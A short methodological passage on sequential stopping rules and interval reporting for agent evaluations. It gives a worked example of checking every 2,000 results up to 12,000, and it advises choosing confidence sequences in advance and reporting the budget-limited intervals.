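Suppose the target is ±5 points, the minimum is 2,000 results, and the evaluator checks every 2,000 results up to a maximum of 12,000. With a 60% pass rate, a rho of 0.9, square-root batch sizes and critical values from matched degrees of freedom, the rule would most often stop at 8,000 or 10,000 results. If the true standard error were known, about 7,000 would be enough.

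If the decision to stop may depend on whether the agent looks better or worse than a baseline, the evaluator should use a confidence sequence or a multiplier for a fixed number of planned checks. They should make this choice before seeing any results.

The report should give the target, the minimum and maximum lengths, the checking schedule, the estimator's settings and the interval at every check. It should also state whether the evaluation stopped because it reached the target or because the budget ran out. If the budget ran out, the evaluator reports the wider interval and doesn't relax the target.
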